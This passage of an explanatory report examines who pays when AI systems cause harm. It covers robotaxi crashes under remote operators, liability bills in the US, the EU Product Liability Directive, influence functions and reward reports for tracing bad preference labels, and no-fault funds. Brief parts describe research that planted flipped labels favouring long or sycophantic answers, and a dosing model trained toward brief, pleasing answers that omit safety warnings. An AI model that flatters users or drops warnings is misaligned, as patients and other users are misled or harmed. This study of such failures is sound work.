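The cyclist would have a much harder case if the car had swerved towards her half a second before impact. No safety driver could have reacted in time, so the driver would not have been careless. She would have to claim against Wayve, Uber or the car's maker, and show that the software was defective or that a company had been negligent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that product liability covers AI inside a physical product would help her, but she would still need experts to explain a driving model she has never seen.

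If the same car had swerved the same way with nobody in the driver's seat and nobody required to monitor it remotely, the insurer would have had to pay without any of this. So having a human supervisor who did nothing to protect the cyclist would make it harder for her to get compensation. Parliament could fix this by extending the insurer-first rule to supervised services. Until it does, Uber and its insurer could promise to handle claims as if the rule applied.

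### Remote operators

A remote operator may drive the car or only advise it. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises reporting by Electrek, describes five Tesla robotaxis that crashed after a remote operator had taken control:

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A kerb and a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
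| May, Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The August crashes damaged only property. The others could have been more serious, since a car that climbs a kerb at 8 miles per hour can injure a pedestrian. In the July 2025 crash, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help before the remote operator took over, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

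Legally, a person who drives a car remotely looks much like any other driver. They owe other road users reasonable care, and Tesla would normally answer for its employees' mistakes. But the Texas rule that makes the owner or permit holder responsible for traffic violations applies while the automated system is driving. When a remote operator has taken over, the operator could have to answer for a violation, even if poor video or a delayed connection contributed to it.

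Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff had never driven its cars on the road. The staff make suggestions, which the software can accept or reject. As an exception, trained staff can move a stuck car forward at up to 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but Waymo said they had done this only in training. A careless suggestion can still be negligent, but a victim would also have to answer the argument that the software made the final decision.

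It is hard to judge the safety of remote driving from the number of crashes, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators intervene. The five crashes make up 14% of the 36 robotaxi incident reports Tesla had filed, but they would amount to one in 10 interventions if operators took control 50 times and one in 10,000 if they did so 50,000 times. Engadget notes that Tesla had earlier asked regulators to redact parts of its crash data as confidential business information, and that the remote operators' role in the first two crashes emerged only when an unredacted version appeared. Waymo also withholds how often its remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't compare Tesla's remote drivers with Waymo's advisers.

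### What Congress would leave to state courts

The US has no federal law on who pays for a self-driving crash. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the leading federal proposal, wouldn't create one. It would require makers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that their system is safe. According to the House committee's summary, the safety case would have to cover subjects such as emergency vehicles, school buses and local traffic laws.

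Under the version introduced in the U.S. Congress, complying with its main safety and reporting rules would not exempt anyone from liability under judge-made common law, so state courts would continue to decide negligence and product claims. States would also keep their powers over traffic law and insurance, but couldn't ban the sale of a self-driving car whose maker had prepared a safety case. It's less clear whether California could still suspend an operating permit after too many notices.

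Companies might still argue that federal rules block particular claims. In 2000 the US Supreme Court held that a similar clause in existing vehicle safety law didn't protect a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately let makers choose other restraints. A company could make the same argument about a design choice that federal safety rules expressly permitted.

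U.S. Congress' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill introduced in August, would go much further by prohibiting common-law liability for failing to exceed federal safety standards. If it had applied to *Benavides*, Tesla could have argued that no federal standard required a better check on McGee's attention. The victims' claim that Tesla had misled him might have survived, because it concerns what the company told drivers rather than how it equipped the car.

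The SELF DRIVE Act would also replace the current federal reporting order for self-driving cars, which could reduce what outsiders learn about crashes. Makers would report a crash if it caused a death, an injury requiring hospital treatment or an airbag deployment, if the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist, or if a vehicle needed towing. The draft joins these conditions with "and", but presumably means that any one is enough. The automated system must also have been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla's two August crashes would fall outside the rule unless a vehicle needed towing. A crash that injured someone after a remote operator had been driving for a minute would also fall outside it.

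The bill is unlikely to pass soon. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026, and Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* reports that the full committee later advanced a broader vehicle safety bill without major self-driving provisions, leaving the SELF DRIVE Act pending. Legislators might have added it to a large highway bill, but according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, such a bill is highly unlikely to pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If the SELF DRIVE Act hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

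### Feedback in investigations and EU law

In the published accounts of Tempe, *Benavides* and the Austin school bus, neither courts nor investigators appear to have asked how human feedback shaped the cars' driving. The Tempe investigation concerned the operator, Uber's safety practices and what engineers had programmed. *Benavides* concerned McGee's conduct, Tesla's claims about Autopilot and the alleged defects. Regulators may have asked about feedback in other cases, or in private, as companies can mark their answers as confidential.

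Both crashes also happened before most of the research on preference-trained driving, so there may have been nothing of this kind to find. In a future case, if a carmaker's instructions told raters to reward comfort and didn't mention cyclists, a lawyer could use those instructions to argue that the company had chosen a dangerous design when a safer one was available.

A safety case might not reveal such instructions. The committee's summary of the SELF DRIVE Act doesn't mention training labels, and a company might show that its cars stop for school buses without explaining how the cars were trained to do so.

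Article 10 of the EU AI Act would help, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to follow suitable practices for their training data, including how they collect and label it. But like the oversight duties in Article 14, it mostly doesn't apply to cars directly. Article 2 leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which already require approval before sale. Once the postponed duties apply, the company behind a high-risk diagnostic model will have to document how people labelled its training data, while a carmaker will have to do so only if the vehicle rules add an equivalent duty.

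## Proving what went wrong, and paying when fault cannot be shown

Documents about how a company labelled its training data help an injured person only if they connect the labelling to the injury. Suppose the man who bled after taking too much blood thinner sues the company that trained the dosing model, and blames the raters' preference for short, firm answers. In a negligence claim, he would have to prove four things:

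| What he has to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The overdose caused the bleed | His medical records |
| The model recommended the overdose | The hospital's software logs |
| Preference training made that recommendation more likely | Versions of the model from before and after the training |
| The company was careless about the preferences it collected | Instructions, labels, complaints and test reports |

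The company or its contractors hold the evidence for the last two. If the company kept the earlier version of the model, an expert could run the man's case 1,000 times on each version. If the earlier version recommended the full dose 40 times and the later one 200 times, at least 160 of the 200 overdoses, or 80%, would be due to the training. That could persuade a civil court, which usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. But this comparison would trace the error only to a stage of training, not to a particular instruction or label.

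### Tracing an error to particular labels

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one piece of its training data had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points that distort a result. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied it to preference labels in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*.

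They start with a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels they trust. The influence of a training label $d$ is

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ describes how the label affects the reward model's internal settings, and $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain those settings. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ describes how the error on the trusted comparisons changes as the settings change. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse at matching the trusted judgments.

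Suppose 15,000 labels all compare an answer containing a kidney warning with one that omits it, and 9,000 favour the warning. The reward model learns to predict that raters will prefer the warning 60% of the time, so its penalty on a specialist's correct label is about 0.51. Removing one of the 6,000 wrong labels would reduce that penalty by only 1/15,000, or about 0.00007, although the wrong labels together have a large effect.

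Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. In one test they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then checked whether influence scores could find the reversed labels. A reversed label ranked as more harmful than an untouched one 80% of the time in the length test and 71% of the time in the sycophancy test. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods reached about 60%.

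The method also found mistakes that nobody had planted. It used trusted comparisons that favoured concise answers to rank the labels in the original data, and people reviewed the 100 ranked most harmful. They judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. Among 100 labels chosen at random, 13 were wrong. Influence scores are therefore a good way to choose labels for review, but a company that deleted every flagged label would lose many correct ones.

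As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough in these experiments, so a few kidney specialists could plausibly write a set for the dosing model. But the comparisons have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

The experiments measured each label's effect on a reward model's error over a whole set of comparisons, so they do not identify the label behind one patient's overdose. The deployed system's answer also depends on later reinforcement learning, the value of $\beta$, any other reward signals and the company's standing instructions to the model. In principle, the formula can estimate a label's effect on the probability of a single answer instead of on the validation error. But it assumes small changes to a mathematically well-behaved model, and Min and colleagues warn that their approximation may become less accurate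 as models grow.

An investigator also needs to suspect the fault already to choose the trusted comparisons. Influence functions can't identify missing labels. If no rater saw a patient with poor kidney function, the fault lies in the choice of questions, and every label in the dataset could be correct.

### Records that would help

For a court, it will often be more useful to know what the raters were asked and could see than to know the effect of each label. Some of the most useful records are fairly ordinary:

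| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Raters' qualifications | Did anyone who judged doses know about kidney disease? |
| Instructions and screen display | Did the company ask for safe answers or clear ones, and could raters see test results? |
| Each rater's vote | Did a specialist object and lose to the majority? |
| Versions of the reward model and system | Which change made the error more common? |
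| Overrides and takeovers | Had doctors or drivers already run into the problem? |
| Reasons for each preference | Did raters choose the answer for its safety or its tone? |

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) shows how to collect people's reasons for their choices during training. In 350 comparisons of paths for a simulated robot crossing rough ground, people chose the better path and selected their reasons from a fixed list that included "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict the choice and the reasons.

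A robot trained on both this reward and the ordinary task reward reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained on the task reward alone. The comparison shows a benefit from human feedback, but not how much the reasons contributed, because the second robot received no human feedback.

Recorded reasons could be valuable evidence even if they didn't improve training. If a clinician had marked the answer without the warning as "easy to follow", the company would find it hard to claim that she had judged it safe. But a fixed list contains only the reasons its designers thought of, and some people may choose an answer first and pick a respectable reason afterwards.

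### Proposals for disclosure

Casper and colleagues list what companies should disclose to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF in safety-critical products. The list covers how they chose and trained the raters, how they selected the examples, what form the feedback took and how consistent it was. It also covers how the reward model handled disagreement, the results of tests and audits, the failures the companies expect, and their plans for catching others after release.

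A single disclosure soon goes out of date if the company keeps retraining the system. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose a document that developers update throughout a system's life. Its six sections cover:

- basic details, including who runs the system
- what the system optimises for, and known ways it could go wrong
- whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions
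- how engineers built the reward and collected the data
- how they tested the system
- how they will maintain it.

The maintenance section includes a changelog that explains each update and what prompted it. It also names "update triggers", events that require the company to revisit the report, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. Gilbert and colleagues argue that existing "model cards", which describe a particular version of a model, don't record this history or the reasons for design choices.

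Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. The report raises questions such as how often Meta would retrain it, which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

Such a report might have helped OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. Staff would have had to write down why they were adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and what evidence would count against doing so. If expert testers' doubts had been a trigger for updating the report, someone would have had to investigate them before launch.

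*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper, argues that regulators also need to know which designs a company considered and rejected. It criticises Tesla for relying on cameras alone without documenting how this affected things like following distance. Records of rejected designs could help an American patient or driver who has to prove that a safer alternative existed.

These documents remain proposals. Gilbert and colleagues wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommendation system, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, but not for a medical product or a commercially available car.

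### Secrecy, privacy, cost and unread files

Companies can reasonably object to publishing their instructions and rubrics, because a competitor could copy work that took experts months. The objection is much weaker if only a court or an auditor would see them, under a duty of confidentiality.

Raters also have a reason to want secrecy. A doctor who labelled 500 answers could be named in a lawsuit over instructions she didn't write. The company could store a code and the rater's specialty and years of experience with each label, and keep names in a separate file that it opens only if a court needs them. This would protect raters less in a small project, where colleagues might easily recognise the only kidney specialist.

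Labels cost little to store. At 10 kilobytes each, 50,000 comparisons take up half a gigabyte. Influence functions need more storage, but Min and colleagues compressed the data for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the total for 100,000 labels from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. Storing video from a fleet of cars costs far more, and so does paying engineers to explain every change.

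A company can also keep excellent records that nobody acts on. In the earlier example of many hands, a manager read the complaints about missing warnings and ignored them, so better files wouldn't have protected the patient. A long report may make a careless company look diligent. Update triggers help only if someone has the authority to delay a release and has to answer for failing to use it.

### What logs and crash recorders capture

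Existing record-keeping law mostly covers what a system did, not how people trained it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of labelling procedures where relevant, but the Act doesn't require them to keep every label or rater's vote. All of these duties have been postponed to dates in 2027 and 2028.

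The EU has required an event data recorder in every new car model sold since July 2024. The recorder saves data such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash. International rules for approved Level 3 lane-keeping systems also require a record of when the system was on and when it alerted the driver to take over. German law requires highly automated cars to store the time and place of each change of control between driver and system, normally for six months, or for three years after a crash. The US doesn't require crash recorders in ordinary cars, but sets standards for those that carmakers install.

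A log could prove that the dosing model received the kidney result and still recommended the full dose, and a crash recorder could prove that the car braked late while the system was driving. Neither record would show that raters had rewarded the model for brevity or the car for smooth braking. Six months is a short time to keep medical logs, because a patient might not learn until much later that software had influenced his treatment.

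### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, would spare many injured people from having to prove how the training went wrong. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

The claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

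The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its preamble says this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and it treats AI providers as manufacturers. It also says that information isn't a product, so a chatbot company might argue that a wrong dose is only information. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided that printing harmful advice about putting horseradish on the skin didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The patient could reply that he is suing over the software that produced the advice. That seems the better reading, but courts will have to settle it.

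If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can protect them during and after the case. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient faced with thousands of pages of training records.

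The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the required evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also gain a presumption of a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

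In the blood thinner case, the man could present his kidney results, the recommended dose and the record of his bleed. If the company refused to disclose its tests, the court would presume a defect, so he would not have to find a bad label. Serious bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the bleed.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never kept its instructions to raters could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The patient could then rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases, but would still have to show that a defect was likely.

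The directive also prevents a licence clause like HeartWise's, or a doctor's mistake, from limiting the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover money from others under national law. If a model developer's defective component made a vendor's product unsafe, both can be liable. The developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions.

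A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence might not help the company in the earlier case of the patient who lost his hearing after taking an antibiotic. The company had taken reasonable care, but old case reports described the danger, so a court could decide that the defect was discoverable. The patient would first have to persuade the court that leaving out a warning for 1 person in 200,000 was a defect at all.

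### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive requires governments to change their national laws, and patients generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. By June 2026, ten member states had published draft bills and only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026) reported that Germany's bill was still in parliament that month. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland hadn't published a draft, although its government had indicated it would meet the deadline.

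Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will operate at the same time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out. It may be hard to tell which set applies to a model that a company retrains every few months. Jones Day says a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules.

In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027, with a final report expected in late 2027. CMS's *Transposition Time* says Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive anyway.

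The new EU rules cover manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not a doctor who merely uses a model. They cover a hospital only in limited cases, such as when it develops its own software. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims that depend on fault. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A patient who accuses a hospital of ignoring a model's known errors therefore still depends on national negligence law.

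### Paying without proof of fault

Legislators can remove the need to prove fault in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the victim has to show | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect caused the damage | The manufacturer |
| Compulsory insurance, as under Britain's insurer-first rule | An insured car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer |
| No-fault fund | The injury meets the fund's conditions | The fund, from taxes or a levy |

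The case for all three is strongest when the victim can't obtain the evidence and the company can spread the cost. The earlier model causes 40 overdoses in 200,000 uses a year. If each causes an average loss of $50,000, the total is $2 million, or $10 per use. Without compensation, 40 patients bear that cost. If the company has to pay it, it can raise its price by $10 per use and also has a reason to reduce overdoses. The preamble to the EU's directive calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem" of sharing such risks fairly.

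A fund can go further by paying for harm without proof of a defect. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment. In return, people generally can't sue for compensation for the injuries it covers. The US has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. The vaccine is presumed to have caused any listed injury that occurs within a set time. The EU's directive lets member states use or create sectoral schemes, preferably without public money, for people harmed by defective products when no one can be held liable or those liable can't pay.

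A fund for medical AI would still have to decide which injuries to cover. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious bleed on the correct dose of a drug and 5% do on the higher dose the model recommends. Of every five patients who bleed on the higher dose, about two would have bled anyway, but no evidence about the training would identify which three the model had harmed. The fund could pay all five in full or pay each of them 60% of their losses.

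### When payment replaces explanation

The main objection is that victims get money but nobody has to explain or correct the error. A company could treat compensation as a running cost. If a rare missing warning costs $100,000 a year in claims but $2 million to fix, financial pressure alone may never lead the company to fix it. A fund that charged every company the same levy would create even less pressure, because a company with a dangerous model would pay no more than its careful competitors.

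Payment would also leave most of the four gaps in responsibility open, because it doesn't explain an error or give anyone the job of preventing the next one. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software, but she also argued for keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate.

The objection applies to negligence claims too, because companies often settle them privately. After Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, the public explanation of the crash came mainly from the NTSB. An insurer that handles every claim against one model might even notice a pattern that would not show up in separate lawsuits, and could charge the company more until it fixed the fault.

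Legislators could also assign compensation and investigation to separate bodies. In New Zealand, an independent commissioner investigates complaints about medical care while the public scheme pays for injuries. A fund for AI injuries could require companies to preserve the relevant model versions and feedback records after each claim, and pass them to a regulator that can order a correction. The patient who lost his hearing would then receive compensation without proving anything about the training, and the regulator could still find out why the warning had become rarer.
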